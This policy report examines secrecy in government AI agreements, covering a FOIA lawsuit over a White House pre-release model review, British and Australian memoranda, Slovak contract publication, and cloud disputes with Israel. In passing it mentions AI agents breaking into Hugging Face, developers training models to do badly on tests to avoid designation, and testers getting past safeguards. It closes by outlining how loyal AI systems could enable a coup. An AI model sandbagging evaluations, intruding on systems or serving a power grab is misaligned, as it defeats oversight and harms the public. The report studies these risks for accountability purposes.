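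ONCD replied that it would need more than the standard 20 days because it had limited resources. On 1 September Protect Democracy sued all four agencies in federal court in Washington. Its *Complaint* (2026) asked the court to order the release of all non-exempt records by 30 September, with an index explaining anything withheld. A separate *Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) sought an order to speed up the requests.

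In the lawsuit, Protect Democracy seeks what it calls the "unclassified procedural and contractual architecture", meaning the rules of the process and the terms on which companies take part. It does not seek the classified benchmarks and thresholds. The case is unlikely to reveal CAISI's testing agreements or the NSA's decisions on particular models, because neither NIST nor the NSA is a defendant.

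Protect Democracy gave several reasons for urgency. Legal protections for companies that share cyber threat information were due to expire on 30 September, and Congress had to decide whether to renew them without knowing how GOLD EAGLE worked. A senior official had said the programme would be "fundamentally challenged" without the protections. New models also appear every few weeks or months, so the government may have made several rounds of decisions by the time an ordinary FOIA case ends.

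The remaining reason for urgency was the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. OpenAI and outside evaluators published detailed reports on it within about six weeks, but researchers could not find out whether the government's review includes tests for that kind of behaviour. This reason is weaker because the framework may contain only procedures, and the answer could be in the classified benchmarks, which Protect Democracy did not request.

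The complaint is one party's account, and other sources support some of its claims better than others:

- The order confirms that only the benchmarking process is classified. It names no statute as the basis for the framework or GOLD EAGLE, and invokes only the Constitution and "the laws of the United States". A truly voluntary programme may not need a specific statute.
- Protect Democracy alleges that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply with the June export directive. Its FOIA letter attributes this figure to the complaint in another lawsuit, so it is an allegation there too.
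- The worldwide shutdown did happen, but it was Anthropic's way of complying with a directive that, according to Axios, barred use by foreign nationals.
- The claim that the government is "deciding which models may be released" goes further than the public evidence, which is stronger on who gets early access than on whether a model may come out at all.

### The government's answer

On 15 September Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories: the framework's text, the documents identifying trusted partners, the GOLD EAGLE terms given to companies, and the legal authority for both programmes. The agencies replied on 30 October that they had found 30 records totalling 60 pages and would release none, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information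 on AI Testing Framework* reported that the agencies refused despite an agreement between the two sides in September. By 6 November Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's grounds for withholding the records.

| Withheld records | Date | Pages | FOIA exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 31 July 2026 | 7 | 1 (classified), 3 (protected by another law), 5 (internal deliberation and other privileges) |
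| Draft executive order on AI security | 24 May 2026 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 emails and letters telling AI companies which trusted partners were cleared | 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 46 | 1, 3, 4 (confidential business information) |

The index of withheld records confirms that officials sent messages clearing particular organisations for early access to a covered model. They sent the first of these messages five weeks before they finished the framework, so they were choosing partners before the rules for doing so were complete. The government justified withholding the names by saying that they derive from "confidential customer lists" submitted to ONCD. Presumably the AI companies proposed customers and the government approved some or all of them, which would fit the order's description of a joint choice.

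The claim that the framework is classified is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. Officials may have classified it afterwards, or it may quote some of the classified threshold. If it does quote the threshold, FOIA would normally require the agencies to black out that part and release the rest, but they say that nothing in the seven pages can be separated out. That seems unlikely, because the document's main subjects already appear in a published order.

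The agencies' other grounds vary in strength. The law cited under Exemption 3, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, mainly protects cyber threat information that companies share, and that does not obviously include rules written by the government. Exemption 5's protection for deliberations is a poor fit for a finished document that officials have shown to companies. The government also invokes the presidential communications privilege, which can cover final documents. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who filed a separate FOIA request for the framework, told The Daily Signal that ONCD and the other agencies "do not have executive privilege".

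On legal authority, the agencies cite only one record, a draft order from 24 May that includes discussion with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. That draft predates the signed order, the framework and GOLD EAGLE. Any later legal analysis may be at the Justice Department, which is not a defendant, or may not exist. The index lists no record described as GOLD EAGLE's terms of participation.

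### The case for confidentiality

The government's best argument for secrecy is that a developer with the exact test questions could train a model to do badly on them and avoid designation, and a foreign government could learn from them which abilities worry the NSA most. One critic, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, told The Daily Signal that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but "no good reason to hide how the program works".

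There is also a reasonable case for withholding partners' names. A customer list is valuable to competitors, and thieves could use a list of organisations with early access to a powerful hacking model to work out where to steal it. The government could reduce both risks by publishing the selection criteria and the number of partners, but not their names.

The case for withholding the framework is weaker. Defenders of withholding it have cited national security and ongoing changes to the document, according to The Daily Signal. But an agency can date and publish each version, as GSA did with the two drafts of its AI clause. Companies might hesitate to join a voluntary programme if they feared it would expose their secrets, but a general set of rules need not contain any.

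Stan argued that secrecy also gives an advantage to the companies that have read the rules. They can plan a release around the review, while a start-up might promise a model to customers before learning that the rules cover it. A coalition from both left and right has called for the framework to be published. But Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute objected in *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* that the benchmarks would remain classified even if the White House released the framework, so the public could not judge their quality.

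### How early access differs from a purchase

When an agency buys a model, the payment usually leaves a record, even if it is uninformative. Pre-release access apparently involves no payment, so there is no ceiling value or obligated amount to report, and a search of SAM.gov would probably find nothing. FOIA requesters also have no agreement number to cite, so they must describe the records from press reports, as Protect Democracy did.

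The terms also affect more people than a usage restriction in a Pentagon contract, which governs what the Pentagon may do with a model. The trusted-partner process determines which banks, hospitals and security firms can use a new model weeks before their competitors or attackers can, although most of them are not party to the agreement between the developer and the government. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) also raises the concern that officials could play companies off against each other for favourable treatment. There is no public evidence that officials chose trusted partners this way, but outsiders cannot rule it out without seeing the criteria.

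An agency that gets a model for testing might also use it for other work. The NSA both spies abroad and defends American networks, and a model that finds unknown software flaws could help with both. The order calls for "use" requirements when the government gets early access. Those requirements might limit officials to testing, or they might let the NSA keep the flaws a model finds or run the model in an operation before the 30 days are over. In an ordinary purchase, a usage policy or a lawful-use clause would cover this. For unreleased models, any answer is probably in the seven withheld pages.

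## How do other governments publish such agreements?

Britain publishes its general agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in full, but those agreements are not binding. British law goes further than American law on binding contracts, requiring most public bodies to publish a copy of any contract worth more than £5 million. The law's exceptions are widest for defence and national security. Slovakia has a stricter rule, under which most public contracts have no effect until the text is online.

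### The British memoranda

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) signed the first memorandum in February 2025. In its *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), DSIT and Anthropic agree to explore how AI could help people find government information and services online. They also agree to continue research on AI security risks with the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government's testing body. The text contains no deliverables, prices or deadlines.

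The second, DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), followed in July. It mentions "justice, defence and security, and education technology", but only as areas that the collaboration "may include". It uses the same wording for a programme to share technical information with AISI and for OpenAI's possible role in new data-centre zones, so OpenAI could do none of these things and still comply with the memorandum.

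The third, DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), dates from December and looks more like a contract. It identifies Google LLC as the legal party, runs for 36 months and has a clause on data protection. It also makes a firmer promise that Google DeepMind will give AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models". But it does not define "priority", so a reader cannot tell whether AISI gets access to a model before release, how long that access lasts, or which safeguards are switched on.

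All three memoranda state that they are "voluntary, not legally binding", and the one with Google DeepMind adds that it creates no financial commitments. This makes them easy to publish, because they contain no prices that rivals could undercut or military restrictions that adversaries could study. Each also allows for separate binding agreements, which would contain any enforceable terms.

Computing's *MPs want to see what's behind the curtain in government’s OpenAI deal* reported criticism that the OpenAI memorandum had no measures of success. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, wanted to know what public data OpenAI could use for training, which the memorandum does not mention. In *OpenAI: Data Protection* (Narayan, 2025), a written answer to Parliament, the junior technology minister Kanishka Narayan said that the memorandum gave OpenAI no access to public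 data.

An MP later asked whether the government had agreed measurable deliverables with the three companies. In *Artificial Intelligence: Procurement* (Narayan, 2026), the minister referred the MP to the published memoranda, which contain no such deliverables, and gave examples of work under way. Anthropic was developing an assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website, and OpenAI was working with the Ministry of Justice. Anthropic describes the GOV.UK project as building on its memorandum. A non-binding memorandum can therefore lead to a deployment whose terms are set out elsewhere.

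The Ministry of Justice's purchase of ChatGPT shows how little the memoranda reveal about such terms. Neither the ministry nor OpenAI would tell The Register, a technology news site, the size of the deal. City AM, a business newspaper, then found it listed in procurement records as £6.75 million over two years, according to Tech Policy Press' *Despite Risks, the UK's Justice System Will Be Powered by ChatGPT*.

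### The AI Security Institute's access to models

The British government discloses less about its agreements to test AI models. At a summit in November 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced a "landmark agreement" with AI companies to test new models before release, but the details do not appear to be public. AISI now has agreements to evaluate models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*. In *Artificial Intelligence: Testing* (Narayan, 2025), the minister said that more than 30 models had been tested, and that the arrangement was voluntary and covered models before and after release.

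The government usually refuses to identify the models. In January 2026 an MP noted that AISI had tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 before its release, and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given equivalent access to their latest models. The minister replied in *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026) that the government "does not give a running commentary" on such matters because of "commercial and security sensitivities". Narayan (2026) gave the same reply in March to a question about xAI's Grok.

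This refusal can be defended because a list of models tested would also reveal which companies had declined, and a voluntary scheme depends on their goodwill. But customers and legislators would want to know whether a company has declined, and disclosing that would not show how AISI tests.

Ministers do not apply the policy consistently either. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* reproduces a House of Lords exchange from June 2026 in which a minister confirmed that AISI had been able to test Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Another member, who wanted legislation to strengthen AISI's position, said that AISI had found ways around the models' safeguards before launch and that Anthropic had released Fable 5 anyway. Narayan had told MPs in March that OpenAI and Anthropic had fixed dozens of vulnerabilities before releasing models, but that does not establish whether Anthropic fixed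 these.

The best public description of what the AI Security Institute (AISI) receives comes from its own staff, who wrote in a blog post that Anthropic and OpenAI had provided "non-public tooling and safeguard details". This description is more specific than anything in the two companies' memoranda, and the access it describes goes well beyond ordinary use of a chatbot.

AISI has a separate research memorandum with Google DeepMind, which the two announced in December 2025 without reproducing the text. AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* promises shared access to "data and ideas", while Isaac and Larter (2025), in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, list "our proprietary models, data and ideas". Google DeepMind also describes three areas of joint research, while AISI describes two. These differences may only reflect drafting,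 but whether the agreement covers models is important. An outsider would also want to know whether Google DeepMind can delay or veto a joint publication, since AISI tests the company's products as well as working with it.

Parliament has had trouble getting answers in person. In September, the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that AISI had taken almost two months to respond properly to a meeting request, then offered a date when MPs would be away. This may have been poor scheduling rather than secrecy, but the committee needed the evidence to finish an inquiry into AI and work.

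### What British law requires for binding contracts

The main provisions of the UK's *Procurement Act 2023* took effect on 24 February 2025, according to Lexis+'s *Confidentiality in Public Procurement under the Procurement Act 2023*. Before signing a contract above certain values, a public body must normally publish an award notice. Within 30 days of signing, it must publish a notice with the contract's details. If the contract's estimated value exceeds £5 million, it must also publish a copy of the contract within 90 days and, in most cases, at least three measures for judging the supplier's performance.

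If the Pentagon's 2025 awards had been ordinary British contracts worth $200 million each, the buyer would have had to publish the text within three months, subject to exemptions. The Pentagon released the text only after a lawsuit, more than a year after the awards.

The Ministry of Justice's ChatGPT deal is large enough for the duty to apply. If the ministry bought it under the new Act and signed in October 2025, a copy of the contract was due by about January 2026. The duty would not apply if the purchase began under the older rules, for instance through an existing framework (a standing agreement with approved suppliers).

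Public bodies publish only notices for smaller deals. A notice from the University of Kent (2026) names OpenAI's British subsidiary as supplier of an AI platform for staff and students, at £3,257,010 before tax. That is below the £5 million threshold, so the university does not have to publish the contract. DSIT, the department that signed the memoranda, recorded a £104,000 purchase of "access to AI models using APIs via an integrated platform" in *API Access OpenRouter* (2025). OpenRouter passes requests on to models from many developers, and the description does not identify any of them.

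Notices do make it possible to count deals. Good Law Project's *Public bodies hand out AI deals for £500m without competition* (2026) used data from a procurement intelligence firm to identify more than 280 AI contracts that British public bodies had awarded without competition since July 2024. The campaign group's count misses Palantir's largest deals because it relies on keywords in the contract descriptions and leaves out frameworks. It also includes contracts that are not for frontier AI, and the largest is with KPMG and Ernst and Young to train civil servants in subjects that include AI. About 60 per cent of the contracts were too small for the law to require a tender.

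#### The national-security exemptions

Section 94 of the Act, reproduced in *Information and notices*, lets a public body withhold information to safeguard national security. The body can also withhold sensitive commercial information, but only if there is an overriding public interest in doing so. That test is harder for a company to meet than FOIA's Exemption 4, which has no such requirement. The body must also disclose that it has withheld information and on which ground, unless doing so would harm national security.

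Another exemption can remove a contract from all or part of the Act in the interests of national security. The UK government's *Guidance to Procurement Policy Note 025* (2026), issued in June, names AI as one of four critical sectors, alongside shipbuilding, steel and energy infrastructure. It tells departments to consider this exemption where they can justify it, and notes that national security may have to take priority over transparency requirements. Officials must decide case by case whether to exempt an AI purchase and keep a written record of their reasons.

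The guidance covers AI purchases of £5 million or more that involve hardware, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. These are roughly the same contracts whose text the Act would otherwise make public. If departments use the exemption often, the duty to publish could apply mainly to minor AI contracts. But the guidance is about protecting supply chains, and a department could restrict who may bid and still publish the contract.

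Defence contracts have further exceptions. According to a UK government factsheet (2023), a public body does not need to publish an award notice for a contract under a defence and security framework. It also does not need to publish a notice of changes to a defence and security contract, or a copy of the amended version. OpenAI and the Pentagon amended their agreement to cover classified networks. Under the British rules, a public body could publish the original version of such an agreement without having to disclose that it had since changed.

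#### British defence notices

British defence notices disclose the value of large contracts but few of their terms. In *UK5* (2025), the Ministry of Defence announced that it intended to award Palantir a follow-on agreement worth £240.6 million. The ministry was fairly open about the software's purpose, which would be to support "live operational decision making across classifications". Palantir's platform has carried other companies' models for the Pentagon, but readers cannot tell from this description whether it will do so in Britain, or under whose usage policy.

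The supplier, Google Cloud (2025), announced another large deal, a contract with the Ministry of Defence that it valued at £400 million. It described a secure British cloud that would help the ministry use new AI technologies. A cloud contract of this kind might include Gemini or only provide the computers on which the ministry runs other software.

The ministry has been more open about Programme Frontier, a planned purchase. The programme is meant to provide "a frontier AI cyber defence capability", according to Defence Online's *Programme FRONTIER* (2026). In a notice to potential suppliers, the Ministry of Defence estimated the total value at about £100 million, with about £8 million for the first contracts, and said it was considering several suppliers. Outsiders can therefore ask about usage restrictions before the ministry signs any contracts. The Pentagon, by contrast, announced its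 May 2026 agreements only after reaching them.

### Australia and the European Union

Australia follows the British pattern. The Australian Government (2026) published its memorandum with Anthropic on 1 April, the day both sides signed it. The text covers exchanges with Australia's AI Safety Institute on risks "relevant to safety and national security", research on AI's economic effects, and possible uses in the public service. The memorandum is "not intended to have legal effect" and gives Anthropic no preference in government purchasing.

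Australia released the full text of its memorandum with Anthropic, which includes a firmer commitment than most of those in the British texts. Anthropic "will align its Australian operations" with the government's published expectations for data centres, so an outsider could compare the company's conduct with a public standard. For an agreement with an ally, between its own safety institute and AISI, Australia published only a summary, *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026).

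The European Union registers AI systems instead of agreements. Its AI Act sets up a public database of "high-risk" systems, such as software that helps decide who gets welfare benefits. Once the rules for those systems apply, a public authority that uses one will have to register its use and summarise its assessment of the effects on people's rights. The entry will not include the contract, and an office that uses a chatbot to draft letters will generally not have to register that use.

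In the EU AI Act's database, entries for policing, migration and border control go into a section that only the European Commission and national regulators can read. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The database could therefore reveal more about a welfare agency's software than an American inventory does, but nothing about a model on a military network.

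### Slovakia's rule that unpublished contracts have no effect

Under most publication duties, a deal can go ahead even if officials ignore the duty. The British duty to publish a copy, for example, does not stop a contract from taking effect if the public body misses the deadline. Slovakia addressed this problem in 2011 by changing both its civil code and its information law. A contract that a public body must publish now takes effect the day after it goes online. If nobody publishes it within three months of signing, the law treats it as never having existed.

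The rule gives the supplier a reason to insist on publication, because a company that starts work under an unpublished contract may have no right to payment. National bodies post their contracts in a central online register. Amendments must also be published so that readers can follow a deal as it changes. The British exception for defence contracts prevents readers from doing this.

The rule exempts employment contracts, and officials remove anything that Slovakia's information law protects, including classified information and personal data. They may also leave out some technical material, such as drawings and project documentation. For an AI contract, leaving out technical material could matter as much as removing classified information, because a technical annex might describe filters or monitoring.

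The main study of the reform is *Not in Force Until Published Online* (2015), by Šípoš, Spáč and Kollárik for Transparency International Slovakia, an anti-corruption group that supported publication. In a poll, about one in ten Slovaks said they had looked up a public contract or receipt online. That is a large share for documents like these, although poll respondents may overstate such activity. The poll cannot show whether publication led to better or cheaper government contracts.

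The effect on procurement is harder to measure. The rule applied to the whole country at once, so there was no similar group of Slovak public bodies without it to compare with, and Slovakia changed other purchasing rules in the same period. *Lights on the Shadows of Public Procurement* (Bauhr, Czibik and colleagues, 2020) analysed more than 3.5 million European government contracts from 2006 to 2015. Tenders that gave more information before the award were less likely to attract only one bidder, while information published afterwards had a weaker association with competition. Slovakia's register publishes contracts after signature, so it may be more useful for scrutiny than for attracting bidders.

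Scrutiny is the main reason to publish military AI terms, so the weaker effect on bidding is not a serious objection. The exemption for classified information is a bigger limit. A Slovak-style rule would probably have put the Pentagon's unclassified 2025 agreements online before work began, including the clauses on risk forecasting and advice on strategy. It would have revealed less of the 2026 amendments on classified networks, because officials could have blacked out the same passages they withheld from The Intercept.

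If a contract can't take effect until it is published, the delay could also be a problem for a military that needs software urgently. Publishing can take minutes, but checking a contract for secrets takes longer. A defence ministry would need an exception for emergencies, with a deadline for publishing afterwards so that the exception did not become routine.

### What some government already does

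The table compares these practices with the four levels of disclosure. It covers what governments publish, whether required or by choice, but not what becomes public through leaks or lawsuits.

| Level | Existing practice | Main gap for military AI |
|---|---|---|
| Existence and price | British notices, including a £240.6 million defence deal | Exempt contracts and some orders under defence frameworks |
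| Purpose and scope | British notices; British and Australian memoranda | Broad descriptions that often omit the model |
| Usage restrictions | Full contract text in Slovakia, and in Britain above £5 million | Security exemptions; unpublished changes to British defence contracts |
| Model-access terms | A one-line promise of "priority technical access" in a British memorandum; any such terms in published contracts | Technical annexes, and testing agreements known only from summaries |

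The British Ministry of Defence publishes the price and general purpose of contracts for software used in live operations, so it is feasible to disclose this much about a defence contract. Governments can also publish the full text of ordinary contracts. Slovakia has done so for more than 15 years, and its penalty for not publishing is severe enough that officials and suppliers cannot treat publication as optional.

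The precedents are much weaker for publishing the usage restrictions and model-access terms in a military contract. British law requires contracts above £5 million to be published by default, but allows officials several exceptions. None of these governments has published a binding defence contract with a frontier AI company that includes those terms. The eight sentences that OpenAI released from its Pentagon contract are therefore still more informative about limits on military use than anything in the British or Australian memoranda.

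## What could outsiders check if the terms were public?

With the complete signed agreements, outsiders could check many of the claims companies and officials have made about military AI. They still could not tell how the Pentagon uses a model, because a contract records only what the parties agreed to.

### Terms, compliance and lawfulness

Suppose a military analyst asks a model to search purchased phone-location records for people who attended a protest. The text of the contract can settle whether its terms allow the search, but not whether anyone ran such a search in breach of them. It also cannot settle whether the search is lawful, since the search may be legal or illegal whatever the contract allows.

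The best evidence of compliance is the usage records: the prompts, the answers and any warnings from a monitor. The Pentagon or one of its contractors normally holds these, and the public is unlikely to see those from a classified network, but others could check on its behalf. The Pentagon's inspector general, an internal watchdog, can demand the department's records, and GAO can examine the records of companies with large prototype agreements. A contract can also give an outside auditor access. Failing that, an employee who has seen a breach can report it to an inspector general or to Congress.

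Each of these routes can fail. The defence secretary may block an inspector general's investigation that needs sensitive operational plans or intelligence, although Congress must then receive an explanation. The department's records may also be incomplete, and an inspector general cannot examine records it never obtained. Toh and Ayoub question whether the Pentagon has the data it needs to monitor its AI systems, because many of them are proprietary.

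Whether an analysis is lawful also depends on facts such as where the data came from and which legal authority the analyst relied on. People who agree on the facts may still disagree about the law. Toh and Ayoub argue that large-scale AI analysis of Americans' personal data conflicts with the Fourth Amendment, whereas Dario Amodei of Anthropic worries that existing law permits much of it. A court could settle the question, but courts normally hear challenges only from people who can show that the surveillance affected them, and the people affected rarely know about it.

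Compliance with a lawful-use clause is harder to check than compliance with a specific ban. If a contract requires only that the use be lawful, proving a breach requires proving that the use was illegal. On its stronger reading, OpenAI's March 2026 sentence on deliberately tracking Americans bans such tracking even when it is legal, so an auditor could identify a breach from the usage records alone.

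### What each document could test

The table lists the main claims that signed contracts could test. Some come from company statements and others from officials.

| Claim | Document that would test it | Finding that would count against it | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company has described its contract accurately | The signed agreement, with its definitions, attachments and any policy it incorporates | A definition or exception that undoes a published clause | How the Pentagon's lawyers interpret the wording |
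| All companies have the same terms | Every company's signed agreement | Different limits on surveillance or weapons, or different control over filters | Whether officials apply the same words in the same way |
| The limits announced at signing still apply | Every numbered modification | A later change that deletes or narrows a limit | Informal waivers and classified modifications |
| The government has no special model with weaker refusals | The statement of work, the definition of each model and the acceptance tests | A deliverable that requires fewer refusals | How the model behaves in daily use |
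| The company controls the safeguards | The model-access terms, and the clause on which document prevails in a conflict | A duty to change filters on request, or a government veto over updates | Whether anyone has changed the safeguards |
| A particular agency does not use the system | The list of authorised users, and that agency's own contracts and orders | The agency's name in any of them | Classified contracts, and results that an authorised user passes on |
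| The deal is worth the announced amount | Funding modifications and payment records | Obligations far below the ceiling value | Whether the work was worth the money |
| The company could detect a breach and end the deal | Clauses on records, audits, suspension and termination | No access to records, or a penalty for suspending service | Whether the company would use its rights |

Most of these claims are much easier to disprove than to confirm. A single signed page could disprove OpenAI's statement that it never agreed to "minimal refusal rates". To confirm it, a reader would need every version of the contract that has been in force. Contract modifications are numbered, so someone who has P00001, P00002 and P00004 knows that one is missing. Even a list of only the numbers and dates would show outsiders how many modifications they had not seen.

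Outsiders would need to see several contracts to compare companies. In February 2026 OpenAI claimed that its agreement had "more guardrails than any previous agreement for classified AI deployments, including Anthropic's". To test this, a reader would need the OpenAI agreement and Anthropic's special usage policy for the Pentagon, which applied through contracts with other firms. The reader would have to compare the model-access terms as well as the usage restrictions, because the same ban on surveillance would protect Americans less if a company had to loosen its filters on request or could not see the usage records.

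Outsiders would find it particularly hard to confirm that an agency does not use a system. OpenAI's contract might list its authorised users and leave out the NSA, but the company could serve the NSA under another agreement. Its separate contract with Cyber Command went unnoticed for months. An authorised office could also run a search for colleagues at the NSA and send them the answer. A careful reader would therefore look for a clause on who may receive a model's output as well as who may log in.

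OpenAI's right to end its contract over a breach may also be weaker than it sounds. A standard clause in ordinary federal contracts requires the supplier to keep working until a dispute is resolved, which can take years. An OTA can omit or replace that clause. With the full text, outsiders could check whether OpenAI could stop service on the day it found a breach or would have to prove its case first. They could also check whether the government had to delete any copy it held of the model's weights when the agreement ended.

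### A hypothetical: fewer refusals and domestic monitoring

Suppose a company already supplies a model for classified networks. It then signs a contract modification that gives an office protecting military bases inside the United States a version trained to refuse fewer requests. The office wants to use the model to scan social media and purchased location data for threats to the bases, and some of the people it finds are planning a peaceful protest at the gates.

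The example is invented, but agencies already buy this kind of material. According to Toh and Ayoub, the Defense Intelligence Agency has bought smartphone location data, and the Coast Guard has bought a tool that collects and analyses social media posts.

If the government disclosed only the contract's existence and price, an outsider would probably not notice the modification. It might not cost anything extra, and the public databases omit classified actions. At most, the record would show a new date, as OpenAI's award record did in March 2026.

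An outsider would first notice a problem at the level of purpose and scope, provided that the description is specific. A task such as "monitoring commercial location data near domestic installations" would alarm any privacy lawyer, but the same work could be described as "force protection support", which would attract no attention.

If the description was vague, outsiders might get their first warning from a change in the usage restrictions. They might compare the old and new texts and find that a ban on tracking Americans now had an exception for "the protection of personnel and facilities". But this works only if the contract already had such a ban, so contracts with weaker limits would give less warning. If a contract had only a lawful-use clause, the parties would not need to change the restrictions, which would be the same in both texts.

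The model-access terms would reveal the lower refusal rate. The lower rate could look harmless on its own, since an office that protects bases has good reason to want a model that will discuss bombs. It looks more worrying alongside the task description, because a model that refuses less might also compile a list of protest organisers.

With all four levels of disclosure, outsiders would know that the Pentagon had permission to monitor people inside the United States with a model that refuses fewer requests. They would not know whether the office using it had investigated one bomb threat or ten thousand protesters. They might find out from the usage records if an inspector general requested them or a concerned analyst came forward, and a court might then rule on whether the monitoring was legal.

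### Microsoft and the Israeli military

Two disputes over cloud services in Israel show what happens when evidence emerges of how the services were used. Both concern computing and AI services in general more than frontier models, but they raise the same contractual questions.

In May 2025 Microsoft (2025) announced that it had reviewed its work for Israel's defence ministry after complaints from employees and the public. The company and an outside firm interviewed dozens of employees, read internal documents and found no evidence that the ministry had broken Microsoft's terms or used its technology to harm people. Microsoft said the relationship was a standard commercial one, so the ministry had to follow the same published policies as other customers. It acknowledged that it could not see what customers did on their own servers, or in the Israeli government cloud that other companies ran.

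That August, The Guardian and the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine reported that Israel's military intelligence agency Unit 8200 had been storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud, Azure, since 2022. According to Lawfare, the stored data amounted to thousands of terabytes. Nine days after the report, Microsoft confirmed that its standard terms prohibited such use and hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate.

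On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had found evidence supporting "elements" of The Guardian's report and had disabled some of the ministry's storage and AI services. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith (2025) explained that the investigators had worked from Microsoft's own records, such as financial statements and messages, and had never opened the ministry's files. Those records showed how much storage the ministry used in the Netherlands. Smith thanked The Guardian, whose sources "had information we could not access".

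Microsoft's first review found no breach, and its second led the company to withdraw services. The main difference was that investigators had outside evidence showing them where to look. The published terms also mattered, because reporters and employees could use them to argue that storing those calls was a breach, and Microsoft could hardly reply that its contract allowed it. But the terms had not prevented the conduct, which had reportedly gone on for about three years.

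The case also shows how little outsiders may learn about compliance even after an investigation. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, which The National (2026) reported on in June, left the earlier findings unchanged. Microsoft had given the ministry a chance to show that its use was allowed, but the summary does not include the ministry's answer. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* objected that nobody had examined what the stored data contained, and that the company did not mention staff departures at its Israeli subsidiary. A month earlier, the digital-rights group EFF had joined Amnesty International and others in asking Microsoft to release its findings, which the public knows through Microsoft's own account.

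Microsoft decided that its own terms justified withdrawing the services, but made no finding on whether the surveillance broke any law. It has since promised stricter reviews before it signs national security contracts, and has opened a channel for employees to report concerns anonymously. The surveillance may have continued, because the ministry reportedly planned to move the data to a competitor's cloud.

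### Project Nimbus

That competitor was Amazon, according to intelligence sources in an October 2025 investigation by The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call, which The Wire republished. Amazon and Google have supplied cloud and AI services to the Israeli government since 2021 under Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract with very different terms from those Microsoft described.

Google has repeatedly said that the ministries using Nimbus agree to follow its ordinary terms of service and acceptable use policy. The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google’s Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024) compares this statement with a 63-page overview of the contract on the Israeli government's procurement website. According to the overview, a set of "Adjusted Terms of Service" are "the only terms that shall apply". The finance ministry refused to release the adjusted terms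 because they were confidential, so it was unclear how they differed from the ordinary ones. But the overview's sentence about which terms took precedence was enough to cast serious doubt on Google's statement.

Leaked finance ministry documents later revealed some of the terms. According to the October 2025 investigation, the terms prohibit Google and Amazon from restricting how Israel uses their services, even when that use breaks the companies' rules. A company that suspended service would face legal action and heavy financial penalties. Israel may use any service as long as it does not break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the technology. This is close to a lawful-use clause, with the customer's own law as the standard. Google and Amazon reportedly won the contract over Microsoft partly because they were willing to accept these conditions.

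Google rejected the investigation's account as an attempt to "falsely imply" that something had changed, but would not say which of Israel's demands it had accepted. The finance ministry said the companies had "stringent contractual obligations that safeguard Israel's vital interests" and declined to disclose "private commercial terms".

One reported clause would have been controversial even without evidence that anyone had used it. If a foreign court ordered a company to hand over Israel's data and forbade it to tell Israel, the company would signal this by sending Israel a small payment based on the dialling code of the court's country. An order from the United States (+1) would mean 1,000 shekels, and one from Italy (+39) would mean 3,900. Former American prosecutors thought that such a signal might violate a court's secrecy order. Israel's finance ministry said the suggestion that it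 makes companies break the law was baseless. The leak did not show whether the companies had ever sent a payment, and Google and Amazon did not answer when asked.

Google had anticipated some of these problems. The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025) describes an internal report, written before the company won the contract, that predicted "very limited visibility" into how Israel would use the services. A consultancy Google hired advised it to withhold AI tools from the Israeli military. A later internal report noted that Israel could extend the contract to as long as 23 years, "with limited ability for Google to walk away".

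The same files describe a team of Israeli employees with security clearances who would receive information from the government that they could not share with Google. OpenAI cites its own cleared staff as a protection against misuse under its Pentagon deal. But a contract can put employees where they would see a breach and also forbid them to tell their employer. Outsiders would need to read the confidentiality terms to know whether OpenAI's staff could report a breach to the company.

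Documents obtained by The Guardian and reported in November 2026 show that the Israeli military moved 3.5 million photographs to Amazon's cloud to track Palestinians with facial recognition, according to Perspektif's *İsrail’in Filistinlileri İzlemek İçin Amazon’un Bulut Sistemini Kullandığı Ortaya Çıktı* (2026). The military had told Amazon about this, according to Sigmalive's *Πώς ο ισραηλινός στρατός χρησιμοποιεί την τεχνολογία της Amazon* (2026). A year earlier, Amazon had said it had no "visibility" into its customers' workloads. Both statements could be true, since a customer can describe work that its supplier cannot see.

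Microsoft had the right to withdraw its services but lacked the evidence until reporters supplied it. If the Nimbus terms are as reported and govern the photographs, Amazon could have all the evidence it needed and still face penalties for acting on it. Someone who knew only that both companies publish acceptable use policies would have expected them to be able to respond in the same way.

### Hidden terms and concentrated power

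The cases so far concern harm to people whom a government watches or attacks. A more far-reaching argument for disclosure is that secret terms could help a few people escape the checks on their power. The fullest version of this argument is in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of very advanced AI.

Forethought's argument starts from the fact that even dictators need soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, which gives many people a chance to refuse. Advanced AI could replace enough of those people to remove this obstacle. The AI systems would be loyal to whomever their developers had trained them to obey. A leader who controlled them might seize power with very few human supporters, even in an established democracy.

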